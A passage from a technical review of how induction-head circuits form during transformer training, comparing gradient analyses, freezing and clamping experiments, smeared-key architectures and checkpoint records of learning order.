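| $v_2$ | 1 position | 0.125 |
| $v_3$ | 2 positions | 0.089 |
| $v_4$ | 3 positions | 0.105 |
| $v_5$ | 4 positions | 0.089 |
| $v_6$ | 5 positions | 0.098 |

The benefit is largest for $v_2$, which corresponds to the previous token. (The paper's closed form for $v_2$ has a sign error, but the lemma holds once it is corrected.) The gradient signal for $v$ is this benefit multiplied by the gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of $W_k$, so the first layer learns which position to attend to only as fast as $W_k$ becomes diagonal.

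Edelman and colleagues call $v_2$ dominant after this step, meaning only that it is the largest entry. With the same illustrative values, $v_2$ is about 0.035 and $v_1$ about 0.034. Two ordinary gradient steps only begin to form a previous-token head.

From $v_2$ on, the even entries in the table are larger than the odd ones, although only $v_2$ belongs in the final circuit. This pattern comes from the mixture of chains. Each chain has a value $\lambda$, the sum of its two probabilities of repeating a state, minus 1, which is positive if the chain tends to repeat its state and negative if it tends to alternate. The dependence between tokens *m* steps apart scales as $\lambda^m$. Looking *m* positions back combines that dependence with the dependence of the next token on the current one, which gives $\lambda^{m+1}$. Odd powers of $\lambda$ have opposite signs in the two kinds of chain and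 nearly cancel on average, while even powers are always positive. Looking back one, three or five positions therefore helps, as it did in the sticky and alternating chains used to illustrate Nichani and colleagues' gradient.

The full transformer developed the same pattern in its first-layer position embeddings shortly before the second drop in the loss. In a run with two states, the pattern was visible after 64,000 training sequences. This fits the minimal model's account, in which a partly learned match directs the first layer. But the pattern is also produced by a shortcut that Gibson and colleagues found, in which the model attends to an earlier state and predicts it directly, without any match. Their formula gives the slope for this shortcut, which for two-state chains is proportional to 1/6 for one position back, zero for two and 1/15 for three. The transformer's residual stream allows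 the shortcut, so the pattern alone is not enough to show that the match was learned first.

### A two-step proof that changes the data

Edelman and colleagues also prove that two gradient steps can reach the bigram solution, but the second step uses different data. The first step uses the ordinary chains and a learning rate of order $1/T^2$, which is large enough to bias $W_k$ toward the diagonal but too small to change *v* noticeably.

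In the second step, both states have the same probability of repeating, drawn from the narrow range $1/2-\varepsilon$ to $1/2+\varepsilon$. The learning rate is of order $1/T$, and a weight decay of 1 erases the old weights, leaving only the new gradient. The diagonal match from the first step still affects the result because the gradient for *v* depends on it and is computed before the old weights are erased.

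In the new data, both tokens are equally common in every chain, so token frequencies no longer push up all the entries of *v*. The narrow range also suppresses the unwanted even entries. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the push on $v_4$ is only about 2.4% of the push on $v_2$. On the original data, $v_4$'s benefit is 41% of $v_2$'s after subtracting the common level of 0.091 from both.

Edelman and colleagues compare this change of data to curriculum learning, where training examples follow a planned order. The proof shows that a diagonal match is enough for the first layer to learn where to attend. But because it relies heavily on the erasure and the new data, it doesn't establish that training on one fixed distribution would finish in this order.

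The learning rates are consistent with a slow second phase. In the appendix, the first layer needs a step larger by a factor of order *T*. (The main text states the opposite, that the first step needs the larger rate, but this contradicts the formal proposition.)

### How the unigram solution could delay the first layer

If the match is still nearly uniform, because its gradient or the learning rate is small, the first layer gets little useful signal. Most of its growth then comes from the uninformative part, which favours $v_1$. A nearly uniform $W_k$ with $v_1$ as the largest entry of *v* is close to the unigram solution, so an unaligned second layer slows the first layer and pushes it toward that simpler solution.

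This mechanism may not carry over directly to a transformer. The minimal model has no softmax, so raising the attention on every position changes its output, whereas adding the same amount to every score in a softmax has no effect. With a uniform match, the first layer would get no gradient through the second layer's attention, as in Muşat and colleagues' model, and so would not move toward the current token. Edelman and colleagues suggest only that the same mechanism, "perhaps manifested differently", operates in the transformer. Their minimal model also spends little or no time at the unigram solution, so it doesn't reproduce the long plateau.

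To test whether the unigram solution delays learning, they trained transformers on a range of two-state distributions. At one end, the next token hardly depended on the current one, so unigram predictions were close to optimal. At the other end, both tokens were about equally common in every chain, so unigram predictions were no better than uniform guesses. They evaluated all the models on the original distribution. The models trained without a useful unigram signal learned much faster and skipped the long plateau.

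The minimal model points the same way. If both states always have the same probability of repeating, the first step changes only the diagonal of $W_k$. For sequences of 100 tokens, the slope for $v_1$ falls from about 5.8*c* to about 0.7*c*. (The paper's corollary gives this slope a negative sign, but adding up the probabilities directly gives a small positive one.)

However, the experiment changed more than the unigram signal. The chi-squared information between neighbouring tokens in a balanced two-state chain is $\lambda^2$, which averages 1/6 in the original data and about 1/3 in the data without a unigram signal. Each token is therefore more informative about the next, which should speed up learning of the bigram solution even if the unigram solution is not a distraction. The runs support the idea that it is a distraction, but they don't separate that effect from the effect of stronger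 dependence between neighbouring tokens. Comparing datasets with equal average $\lambda^2$ would separate the two.

### What the full transformer's attention can show

Edelman and colleagues report that the second layer also seems to be learned first in the transformer, but that the evidence there is "not so clear". Their attention maps for one fixed input suggest why. The maps start out uniform, and by the end of training each first-layer position attends to the one before it, while the last token attends to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences.

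In between, the second layer's map depends on what the first layer has written, as described earlier. Edelman and colleagues warn that the map could therefore look very different from its final form even if the second layer's weights were almost fully trained. The appendix also plots attention scores before the softmax, but these depend on the first layer too.

The minimal model avoids this difficulty because $W_k$ and $v$ are separate and easy to read. It also has no output memory, so in this model "second layer first" means "matching memory first". In the transformer, the early move to the unigram solution could come entirely from the output memory. According to *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, earlier studies of induction heads and in-context Markov chains didn't explore whether attention or output has to be learned first.

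### Why training pauses at simpler solutions

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus through the shape of the loss. In their task, the next token depends on the previous *n* − 1 tokens, again with new probabilities for every sequence. A *k*-gram solution finds earlier places where the last *k* − 1 tokens occurred and counts what followed. The unigram solution has *k* = 1 and the bigram solution has *k* = 2. They call the solutions with *k* below *n* sub-*n*-grams, and show that the gradient is almost zero at all of them.

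The gradient for any parameter is the average of the prediction error times that parameter's effect on the prediction. In the sticky two-state chain from the previous section, which repeats its state 90% of the time, the unigram solution always predicts a with probability 0.5. This is 0.4 too low after an a and 0.4 too high after a b. If changing a parameter has the same effect on the prediction in both cases, the errors cancel and that parameter gets no gradient, even though the model is wrong after every token.

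More generally, suppose that within any one chain the effect of every parameter depends only on the last *k* − 1 tokens. The gradient is then zero as soon as the model predicts correctly given those tokens, even if older tokens would improve the prediction. Varre and colleagues show that this approximately holds when attention is sharp and the heads needed for older tokens have zero value matrices. If *s* is the strength of the attention scores, the gradient at a *k*-gram solution has size

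$$\sqrt{s}\;O\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\|p_k-\hat p_k\|^2\bigr) + O\bigl(T\sqrt{s}\,e^{-s}\bigr),$$

where $p_k$ is the true distribution given the last *k* − 1 tokens and $\hat p_k$ is the model's estimate from the context. The first term comes from having a limited number of examples in the context, and the second from attention that isn't perfectly sharp. Both vanish as *T* and *s* grow together. The paper says that the first term decays exponentially in *T*, but the average squared error of a frequency estimate normally falls only like 1/*T*, so long contexts should leave a larger gradient than the paper suggests.

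For the bigram solution and above, the first term comes entirely from the second layer's key matrix. The first layer's gradients contain only terms that vanish exponentially as attention sharpens. So the remaining signal is in the second layer, but it doesn't activate the missing first-layer head, whose value matrix is still zero.

In the paper's construction of the unigram solution, the second layer's query and key matrices and the first layer's value matrices are all zero. The gradient of each contains at least one of the others as a factor, so all these gradients are exactly zero at any sequence length. Neither layer moves first from this point unless noise disturbs it. A network with small random weights only starts near this point, so it can still get a weak signal from the running average in the first layer.

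Varre and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a trigram task, in which the next token depends on the previous two. The two heads in the first layer initially attended evenly to all earlier tokens. At a later plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like the bigram solution. The model left that plateau when the second head moved its attention to the token two positions back. The total gradient stayed small on the plateaus and spiked between them.

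In all five seeds that Varre and colleagues compared, the heads learned to attend to the previous token before the one two back, although both are equally informative about the next token. They suggest that the previous token is easier to use because the last layer already has the current token to match it with. To match older tokens, the model must first also copy forward the token before the query.

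These plots show that the first layer changes when the model leaves a plateau, but they don't track the second layer's query and key matrices, so the match could have started changing earlier. The main experiment also fixed the second layer's value matrix, so it can't show when the output memory is learned. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing blocks of parameters can hide how value and attention weights develop together.

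### Leaving the unigram plateau in a finite context

Gibson and colleagues analysed both layers on nearly the same Markov-chain task, with ten states instead of two or three. Their reduced transformer mixes four predictions. One repeats the current token, one uses the first layer's output, one uses the tokens the second layer attends to, and the last uses the first layer's output at those tokens' positions.

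Early in training, the weight on repeating the current token falls quickly to zero, because repetition is a poor guess on average. The other three predictions are identical while attention is uniform, since they all give the token frequencies. Each gets about a third of the weight, and the model is on the unigram plateau. The output side therefore moves first, but it isn't finished, because the final solution puts all the weight on the tokens that the second layer attends to, and the three predictions stay identical until attention changes.

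A rough calculation that replaces every average over the context with its expected value gives zero slope for both attention parts on this plateau. In this approximation, only their product affects the loss, so both could just as well become negative together. A more careful calculation gives the small positive slopes described earlier, which come from the running average for the match and from the direct shortcut for the previous-token head. With ten roughly equally common states and 256 tokens, these formulas predict that the match starts about six times as fast as the previous-token head.

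The slopes also determine how long the plateau lasts. When the loss counts only the last prediction, Gibson and colleagues predict that the plateau's length is proportional to $T/\log T$, so doubling the context from 256 to 512 tokens makes it about 1.8 times as long. They confirmed this scaling in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without the first feed-forward layer. The slopes vanish as the context length goes to infinity, in agreement with Varre and colleagues' result, but in any finite context the match has a nonzero slope, so gradient descent can start learning it without noise.

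## Experiments that freeze or fix one part during training

The gradients in the Markov-chain models predict which part of the circuit can start learning while the others are untrained. Researchers can test such predictions by freezing one part and checking whether the rest still learns, or by supplying a finished part at the start and measuring how much sooner the loss falls. Neither experiment shows the order in which an unmodified network learns, because the intervention changes the gradients that every other part receives.

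### Freezing matrices for the first 300 steps

Bietti and colleagues ran their freezing experiments on the simplified transformer with three trainable matrices and no feed-forward layer. They used their usual 65 characters, 256-token sequences and 128-dimensional embeddings. Each sequence had five triggers, drawn at random in proportion to character frequency, and the tokens that followed them came from a uniform distribution. The loss counted only the tokens after a trigger's second and later occurrences, all of which an induction head can predict.

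Each training step used 512 fresh sequences. Some of the matrices stayed at their random starting values until step 300, when the model had seen about 150,000 sequences, and then trained along with the rest.

| Trained before step 300 | Result |
|---|---|
| Both attention matrices, without the output memory | Neither learns |
| Output memory alone | It learns the right pairs, but accuracy stays poor |
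| Output memory and matching memory | The matching memory learns |
| Output memory and previous-token head | The previous-token head learns with more difficulty |
| All three | The attention matrices learn better than they do separately |

The gradient calculation in the same paper predicts this pattern, but it assumes the matrices start at exactly zero, whereas the frozen matrices here were random. A random output memory passes some gradient to the attention matrices. If its entries have variance 1/*d*, it gives each pair of tokens a random score with a magnitude of about 0.09. Because the output tokens are uniform, the matching memory's signal depends on the average score of the 65 correct pairs. That average has a magnitude of only about 0.01 and is as likely to be negative as positive. So the gradient is weak and may point the wrong way, which would explain why the attention matrices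 made no progress.

The figure's caption concludes that the output memory "can and must be learned before" the attention matrices. The runs support the slightly weaker claim that the output memory must start learning first, because they compare an output memory that can't train at all with one that can. They don't show that it must finish learning before the attention matrices start.

Bietti and colleagues also make a limited claim about the two attention matrices. They write that the second layer is learned before the first "in the sense that" the matching memory is easier to learn with the previous-token head frozen than the previous-token head is with the matching memory frozen. An untrained first layer still gives the matching memory a running average of earlier tokens. A frozen random matching memory gives the previous-token head only a weak signal with a random sign. Training both together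 helped, possibly because each improves the other's gradient, as happens near the end of training in the three-parameter model.

The previous-token head learned positions before 64 much faster than later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the head mostly needs to work where a trigger first appears, which is usually early. A character that makes up 5% of the text has about a 96% chance of appearing in the first 64 tokens, and one that makes up 1% has about a 47% chance. How early in training the previous-token head counts as learned therefore depends on which positions the recall probe includes.

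The trained weights were similarly uneven. In a model trained with three random triggers, the previous-token head had weaker links at late positions, and the matching memory had weaker links for some triggers, apparently the rarer ones such as capital letters. The output memory's links were nearly equal in strength because every character was equally likely to follow a trigger. Some of the output memory's lead in recall could come from this even spread of examples rather than from its place in the circuit.

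Comparisons of speed can also depend on the random seed. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) froze one layer of a two-layer model for the first 1,000 steps and measured when it learned eight tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. Freezing the output layer delayed copying from step 800 to step 1,300, and freezing the input layer delayed it to step 1,200. For addition, freezing the output layer delayed learning by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer sped it up by 8,000. With another seed, both delayed addition. These are not induction tasks, but they suggest caution about inferring which component is learned first from which freeze delays learning more. This caution applies more to Bietti and colleagues' comparison of the two attention matrices, which found a difference in degree, than to their finding that attention doesn't learn without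 the output memory, which the gradients explain.

### Recall during joint training

Bietti and colleagues also trained all the matrices together, with the feed-forward layer restored and every token counted in the loss. The model learned ordinary character pairs first. The output memory's recall also rose quickly, but predictions after triggers improved only a little at that stage. The researchers attribute the full circuit's later formation to slower learning in the attention matrices.

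These curves come from training with no part frozen, so they are direct evidence that the output memory is learned first, as measured by recall. They are less informative about the two attention matrices, which Bietti and colleagues describe as slower but do not rank. Recall also does not measure the strength of links, so the output memory's links may still have been weak.

Later in training, the output memory's recall and the feed-forward layer's match to the character-pair frequencies both got slightly worse. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer had started to use the induction head's output, for instance to decide whether a repeated character was a trigger. If so, their target matrices may no longer describe the best solution, and the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model was forgetting.

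Changing the data slowed the circuit in different places:

- With fewer triggers, or with fixed triggers that were less common, the output memory seemed to be the slow part. Both changes reduce the number of output tokens in the data.
- With random triggers instead of fixed ones, the attention matrices seemed to be the slow part, since the matching memory had to store many more characters.

The matching memory's recall is not comparable across these runs because, when triggers are fixed, the probe tests only those triggers. It tests one pair in the run with one fixed trigger and up to 65 pairs when any character can be a trigger.

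In another comparison, the tokens after triggers followed ordinary character-pair frequencies instead of a uniform distribution. The output memory and the matching memory then stored their pairs less well, perhaps because the feed-forward layer could already predict many of those tokens, which left little error to learn from. The previous-token head's recall was about the same in both runs, so this head evidently doesn't need a well-trained second layer. This fits Nichani and colleagues' proof that even a very weak match can guide the first layer.

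Recall curves looked similar in a more standard model with trained embeddings, layer normalization and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head accounted for most of the attention to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour, so each part no longer had a single matrix to freeze or probe.

### Making one computation perfect from the start

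Singh and colleagues fixed some of a network's internal activations at ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping. The rest of the network still receives gradients, so the loss curve shows how fast it learns when it doesn't have to learn the clamped computation.

The network's task is to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. In a sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A", A and B are handwritten characters, 0 and 1 are labels, and the right answer is 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network can't memorize them. The standard setting has 50 character classes and five possible labels. The network has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers.

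Without clamps, the loss first fell to about 0.69, the value expected when the network guesses evenly between the two labels in the sequence. It stayed there for a while, then dropped abruptly to nearly zero as induction heads formed. Guessing evenly among all five labels would give a loss of 1.61, so the network had learned to output labels from the context before it could pick the right one.

Some of the early guessing came from the first layer. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output, the loss rose at checkpoints before the abrupt drop but not at the end of training. So although the plateau looks like an early output memory, as in Reddy's similar task, it doesn't show that the second layer's output memory was finished.

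Several second-layer heads became induction heads in this network. Any one of them could learn the task alone, but more slowly. For the clamping runs, Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest head, which reached 98% accuracy when they switched off the others after training.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations because weights don't transfer well between networks. Two trained first layers can do the same job but write their results along different directions of the residual stream. When they fixed the first layer to weights from a finished run, the second layer learned much faster if that run had the same starting seed as the new one.

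Each clamp covers some of the five computations:

- **Previous-token attention.** One first-layer head always puts all its attention on the position before.
- **The whole first layer.** The second layer computes its attention as if the sequence were "A A 0 B A", where each position except the last holds the previous token. It then takes its values from the original sequence.
- **The match.** The second-layer head always puts all its attention on the right label, so nothing remains to learn except copying that label to the output.
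- **Copying to the output.** The head's attention scores for the two labels become the network's final scores for them, and every other label is ruled out.

### How the loss fell under each clamp

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 |
| Previous-token attention | Copying the token forward, match, output | Similar plateau and drop, at nearly the same time |
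| Whole first layer | Match, output | Much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 |
| Match, including the first layer's part in it | Output | Smooth exponential fall, no abrupt drop |
| Copying to the output | First layer, match | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| Whole first layer and copying to the output | Match | Close to exponential |

Singh and colleagues give these durations in "iterations", which are probably training sequences rather than updates. A standard run lasts about a million sequences in batches of 32, or about 31,000 updates.

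Singh and colleagues explain the shapes of the loss curves with a small model in which three vectors must multiply together to give a target. If all three start near zero, learning is slow at first and then abrupt because the vectors are multiplied. If one vector is already correct, the plateau is shorter. If two are correct, the third approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve. A smooth curve in the real network therefore suggests that only one part remains to be learned, while an abrupt drop suggests that there are at least two unlearned parts that depend on each other. They used this reasoning to identify their three subcircuits.

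Previous-token attention alone was not the bottleneck, since supplying it hardly changed the curve. This may be partly because the sequences were short. In "A 0 B 1 A", an untrained first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far, so it gives A half its attention at the first label and a quarter at the second. Whether the query is A or B, the head's attention to that character is 0.25 higher at the correct label than at the other label. A perfect previous-token head would raise this difference to 1, only a fourfold improvement. In a context of 256 tokens, the improvement could be more than a hundredfold.

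Clamping several first-layer heads to the previous token also made little difference, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues also removed first-layer heads from the trained network while holding the second layer's attention fixed. Accuracy fell to 34% when they removed the five heads that don't attend to the previous token, but was 99.85% when they removed the three that do. So in this network, copying to the output depends on the first layer as well as the second-layer output memory.

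Supplying either the whole first layer or the copying shortened the drop considerably. The drop was shorter with the copying supplied, but this doesn't prove that copying was the larger obstacle, because each clamp supplies more than one finished part. The first-layer clamp gives the second layer separate, clean inputs for keys and values, while a normal network has to pick both out of the same vector. The copying clamp rules out three of the five labels and turns attention scores directly into predictions. In an ordinary head with nearly even attention over five positions, a small difference between two scores becomes a difference in attention only a fifth as large. The match therefore gets a stronger gradient under this clamp than it would from a perfect output memory of strength 1.

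The data also affected which subcircuit held up learning. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of character classes or the number of labels, the abrupt drop in loss generally came later. With the other two subcircuits clamped, more classes slowed the match but not the copying, and more labels slowed the copying but not the match. With only the first layer clamped, both changes caused delays, and it was impossible to tell from the loss curve which second-layer part was responsible.

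This agrees with Bietti and colleagues' result that more possible triggers slow the learning of the attention matrices. It also qualifies Reddy's analysis, in which having more possible labels than context pairs gives the output side an early signal. Reddy's simplified model uses one number for the output of all labels. Singh and colleagues' network must learn a separate output for each label, and each label appears in only 2/*L* of the sequences, where *L* is the number of labels. A larger label set can therefore make copying more useful early in training but slower to learn.

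### What a clamp can reveal about order

Singh and colleagues also made the repairs after training, by taking checkpoints from an ordinary run, replacing one attention pattern with a perfect one and measuring the loss. The loss fell earlier in training when the second layer's attention was perfect than when only the first layer's was. They conclude that the model learns to copy to the output faster than it learns the larger group of computations that remains after the first-layer repair.

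Since these checkpoints came from normal training, this is closer to a record of the order of learning than the clamped runs are. But the larger group includes copying to the output, and perfect first-layer attention can't produce the right answer until the network can also copy it, so the larger group could hardly have come first. The gap is more informative because it means that copying to the output worked well while something else was still missing, possibly the match or the first layer's copying step.

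The output side also learns faster when attention is better. In another set of runs, Singh and colleagues clamped the second-layer head to an imperfect pattern, for example with 70% of its attention on the right label and 30% on the wrong one. As the pattern got worse, the loss still fell smoothly but more slowly. When the head split its attention evenly, the network didn't use it and learned through the other heads, with the usual abrupt drop in loss. With all the attention on the wrong label, the loss again fell exponentially, because the network learned to subtract that label from a copy of both labels. So the output memory can begin to form under uniform attention, but its learning still depends on the match.

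A long delay caused by one part doesn't show when the network learns that part. This is easy to check in the three-parameter model of Muşat and colleagues, because its learning order is known to be top-down. The table gives the approximate time for 16 pairs until the query puts half its attention on the right label, computed by numerically integrating the model's equations.

| Supplied from the start | Approximate time |
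|---|---|
| Nothing | 630 |
| Output memory at strength 1, still free to train | 615 |
| Matching memory fixed at strength 5 | 80 |
| Perfect previous-token head | 30 |

Supplying the previous-token head saves the most time, even though the untouched model learns it last. This does not show that a network must learn the previous-token head before it can do anything else. Most of the 630 units are spent on the matching memory's slow start while the first layer is still poor. Supplying the output memory saves little because the model learns it quickly anyway. A clamp therefore measures how much time the rest of the circuit loses while a part is unfinished, not the part's place in the learning order.

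### Supplying a trained second layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, tested the opposite case, in which the second layer is ready and the first has to learn. They again used sequences of two labelled images and a query, but with 12,800 classes. Each class always had the same label in their standard data, so the network could use either the example in the context or a label memorized during training. It first developed an induction head, then later switched to a mixed strategy that used the memorized label for the query but still relied on that label appearing somewhere in the context.

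They then trained a new network on data with random labels, where only the induction strategy works. Trained from scratch, the network got stuck on a plateau, but it learned quickly when they fixed the second layer and the final output weights at their values from the end of the standard run. The first layer can therefore learn quickly if the second layer is already in place, as the multiplication rule predicts.

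The standard run had used an induction head earlier, which might have shaped those second-layer weights. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues took second-layer weights from a run on data that an induction head couldn't solve. Only weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run let the new network learn induction. Earlier weights were presumably too undeveloped, and Singh and colleagues suggest that later ones had become too specialized for the other strategy.

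These experiments supply the matching memory and the output memory together, so they can't show which of the two the first layer needed before it could develop. They do show that the second layer can be useful to a previous-token head without having developed alongside it.

The standard run also shows that a network can lose a part it has learned. When the network switched strategies, its second layer barely changed, but the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Measuring only at the end would miss the previous-token head that had formed and worked earlier.

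### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could use the previous token without help from an earlier layer. In their "smeared key" models, the key of head *h* at position *j* is a mixture of the usual keys at that position and the one before:

$$\tilde k_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and $\alpha^h$ is a single number the model learns for each head. The first token keeps its ordinary key. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ falls close to zero, the head compares the current token with the token before each position, as an induction head must. The values stay unsmeared, so the head still copies the token at the position it attends to.

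Olsson and colleagues expected one-layer models with this change to show the abrupt improvement in in-context learning that normally requires two layers, and thought deeper models might improve earlier. They trained one-layer and two-layer versions on natural text, with ordinary models of the same size as controls.

The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the abrupt change, while the ordinary one-layer model never did. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. One-layer models therefore need access to the previous token, not depth as such, to go through the change. The results also mean that ordinary two-layer models spend some of the time before the change learning to get that access.

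The smear starts the model much closer to a working previous-token head, though the model still has to learn how far to move each $\alpha^h$. If $\alpha^h$ begins at zero, half of each key comes from the previous token, whereas an untrained first-layer head that attends evenly gives that token only 1/500 of its attention at position 500. With the smear, the model also doesn't need to write a copy of the previous token into the residual stream and read it back from the right directions. The smear therefore resembles Singh and colleagues' clamp on the whole first layer more than their clamp on attention alone.

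Both main accounts of the order predict an earlier change. If the previous-token head comes first, supplying its information removes the first stage of training. If it comes last, the same information strengthens the matching memory's gradient from the beginning, as in the three-parameter model. The experiment identifies an obstacle but can't distinguish between the two orders. It also doesn't show when the output memory is learned, which the smear leaves untrained.

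Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea by mixing both keys and values with those of the previous position. They trained models on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which every repeated token was followed by the same token as before. A one-layer model with this mixing learned the task much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Giving the ordinary model up to four layers didn't make it learn faster.

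Xu and colleagues contrast this with the top-down account. They argue that induction is easy to learn with shifted keys and values, and that a head with lucky starting values can partly do induction before training. However, their mathematical analysis sets the query, key, value and output matrices to the identity and uses the same embeddings for input and output, so the matching memory and the output memory are complete at the start and only the mixing weights remain to be learned. This shows how quickly induction can appear when a model needs no previous-token head and has a second layer that already works, but it doesn't contradict an account of how an ordinary model learns those parts.

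*Patterning* (2026) left the network unchanged and varied how much weight the training loss gave to tokens that continue a repeated pattern, training four models with different seeds at each weighting. With more weight on these tokens, induction heads developed sooner, and previous-token heads showed a similar shift. This suggests that some of the gradient for previous-token heads comes from the induction task, because their timing should have depended less on the weighting if they formed entirely for other reasons. But since both kinds of head shifted together, the result doesn't show which formed first.

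### Do the three sets of results agree?

The findings on the output memory are compatible. Bietti and colleagues found that the output memory can be learned while attention is still uniform, and that the attention matrices need it. In Singh and colleagues' checkpoints, copying to the output worked while another part of the circuit was still missing. The experiments with smeared-key models don't test the output memory separately.

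The results seem to conflict more over the first layer. In Bietti and colleagues' runs, the matching memory could learn with the previous-token head frozen. Yet Singh and colleagues' network learned much faster when the first layer's work was done for it, and the change happened earlier in Olsson and colleagues' models when they had smeared keys. The three-parameter model gives both results because its matching memory can start learning from an untrained first layer but learns much faster from a fully trained one.

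Singh and colleagues' attention clamp still seems to conflict with the smeared-key result, since perfect previous-token attention hardly helped their network. Context length probably explains part of the difference, since Singh and colleagues used five tokens and Olsson and colleagues used thousands. With the clamp, the network also still had to learn to write the copied token and read it back, whereas smeared keys remove both steps. When Singh and colleagues supplied those steps as well, their result moved in the same direction as Olsson and colleagues'.

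There is much less evidence for the order in which the two attention parts are learned. Singh and colleagues' match clamp fixes the second layer's final attention pattern, which makes the first layer's contribution to that pattern unnecessary, so it can't show how a previous-token head would learn from a finished match. Their later experiment trains the first layer under a finished second layer, but that second layer includes the output memory. Smeared keys help the match, but they don't test whether the match helps the previous-token head. Only Bietti and colleagues froze each attention matrix in turn while the other trained, and they used a simplified transformer with one head per layer and fixed random embeddings.

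## Order of appearance in small transformers trained without intervention

The most direct evidence about learning order is a record of when each part of an induction head appears during ordinary training, provided the measurements can distinguish the parts. Experiments that freeze or supply one part are less direct because they change the gradients that reach the others.

Three studies recorded both layers during such runs. Olsson and colleagues tracked the attention heads of small language models trained on natural text. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked a two-layer language model at more closely spaced checkpoints. Gibson and colleagues measured both attention layers of a transformer trained on random Markov chains.

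| Study | Model | Training data | Checkpoints | Scores plotted over training | Order seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 1 to 6 layers, 12 heads per layer, with and without feed-forward layers | About 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code | Every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens | Prefix matching, and a match score that depends on both layers | Parts not separated |
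| Hoogland and colleagues | 2 layers, 8 heads per layer, attention only, 3.4 million parameters | About 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection | Saved every 10 steps, mostly analysed every 100, or about 10 million tokens | Previous-token attention and prefix matching | Previous-token heads, then induction heads |
| Gibson and colleagues | 2 layers with feed-forward layers, 64-dimensional residual stream | Markov chains with ten states | Throughout training | Previous-token attention and induction attention | Together, or the previous-token head alone, depending on the data |

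### Scores that mix the two layers

In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the abrupt change came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. About 40 checkpoints fall in that window, enough to show a fairly short gap between when two components form. Their larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. The number of training steps doubles from one checkpoint to the next, so only one or two fall near the change.

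The paper gives each head three scores at every checkpoint. The previous-token score is the head's average attention to the preceding position in a training text. The prefix-matching score is its attention to the positions an induction head should attend to, measured on 25 random tokens repeated four times. The copying score compares how much the head raises the predictions of the tokens it attends to with how much it raises those of other tokens. Together, the scores relate to all three parts of the circuit, but the paper plots only prefix matching over training.

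It also plots a match score computed from the weights. For a second-layer head and an earlier head *h*, the calculation starts with the matrix

$$M_h = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, W_E .$$

$W_E$ contains the token embeddings, $W_{OV}^h$ determines what head *h* writes about a token, and $W_{QK}$ is the second-layer head's combined query and key matrix. Each entry of $M_h$ is the score between a current token and a token copied by head *h*. If the diagonal entries are large, the second-layer head matches identical tokens. Their sum, the trace, measures the matching memory together with the first layer's copying step and doesn't depend on where head *h* attends.

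However, Olsson and colleagues multiply each $M_h$ by head *h*'s previous-token attention before adding up the matrices and taking the trace. If the trace of $M_h$ is 10 and head *h* gives the previous token 2% of its attention, the head contributes 0.2 to the score. If the attention rises to 80%, the contribution rises to 8 with no change in the second layer. The plotted curve therefore can't show which layer was learned first, though the unweighted trace would have come much closer to showing it.

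The same paper also shows the effect of removing one head at each checkpoint. In the published curves, all attention patterns stay fixed at the values recorded before the removal. When the removed head is a previous-token head, the second layer still attends as if it were there, so the curve leaves out the head's effect on second-layer attention, which is what makes it part of an induction head.

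Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the abrupt change has a more general cause, with the model learning at that point to pass information between layers through the residual stream. Several circuits could then form at once. This would make it more likely that the induction-head components appear together, but their plots are not enough to test this explanation.

### Previous-token heads before induction heads in a language model

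Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how freely the weights can change without raising the loss (a lower value means more freedom). They placed the boundaries where the coefficient levelled off, without using the attention scores, so the stages give an independent timeline for what the heads were doing.

| Steps | Tokens seen by the end | Main changes |
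|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | 0.09 billion | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | It uses position information and learns common strings of three and four tokens; some first-layer heads attend slightly more to the previous token |
| 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Previous-token attention rises in the two first-layer heads that later belong to the circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | 1.74 billion | Prefix matching rises in two second-layer heads, and in-context learning improves |

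The previous-token heads came first, judged by when attention started to rise, but the two developments overlapped because previous-token attention kept rising in the last of these stages. The two starts were separated by a 2,000-step stage, twenty times the usual spacing of the analysed checkpoints, so coarse sampling doesn't explain the gap. The stage boundaries are hard to see in the loss, so anyone watching only the loss could easily have missed that the two developments started separately.

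The previous-token score comes from random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, and the prefix-matching score from random sequences of 128 tokens in which one token occurs twice. Uniform attention would score about 0.03 on the first test and 0.01 on the second. (The paper's appendix defines prefix matching as attention to the first occurrence of the repeated token, but an induction head attends to the token after it. This is probably a slip in the wording.)

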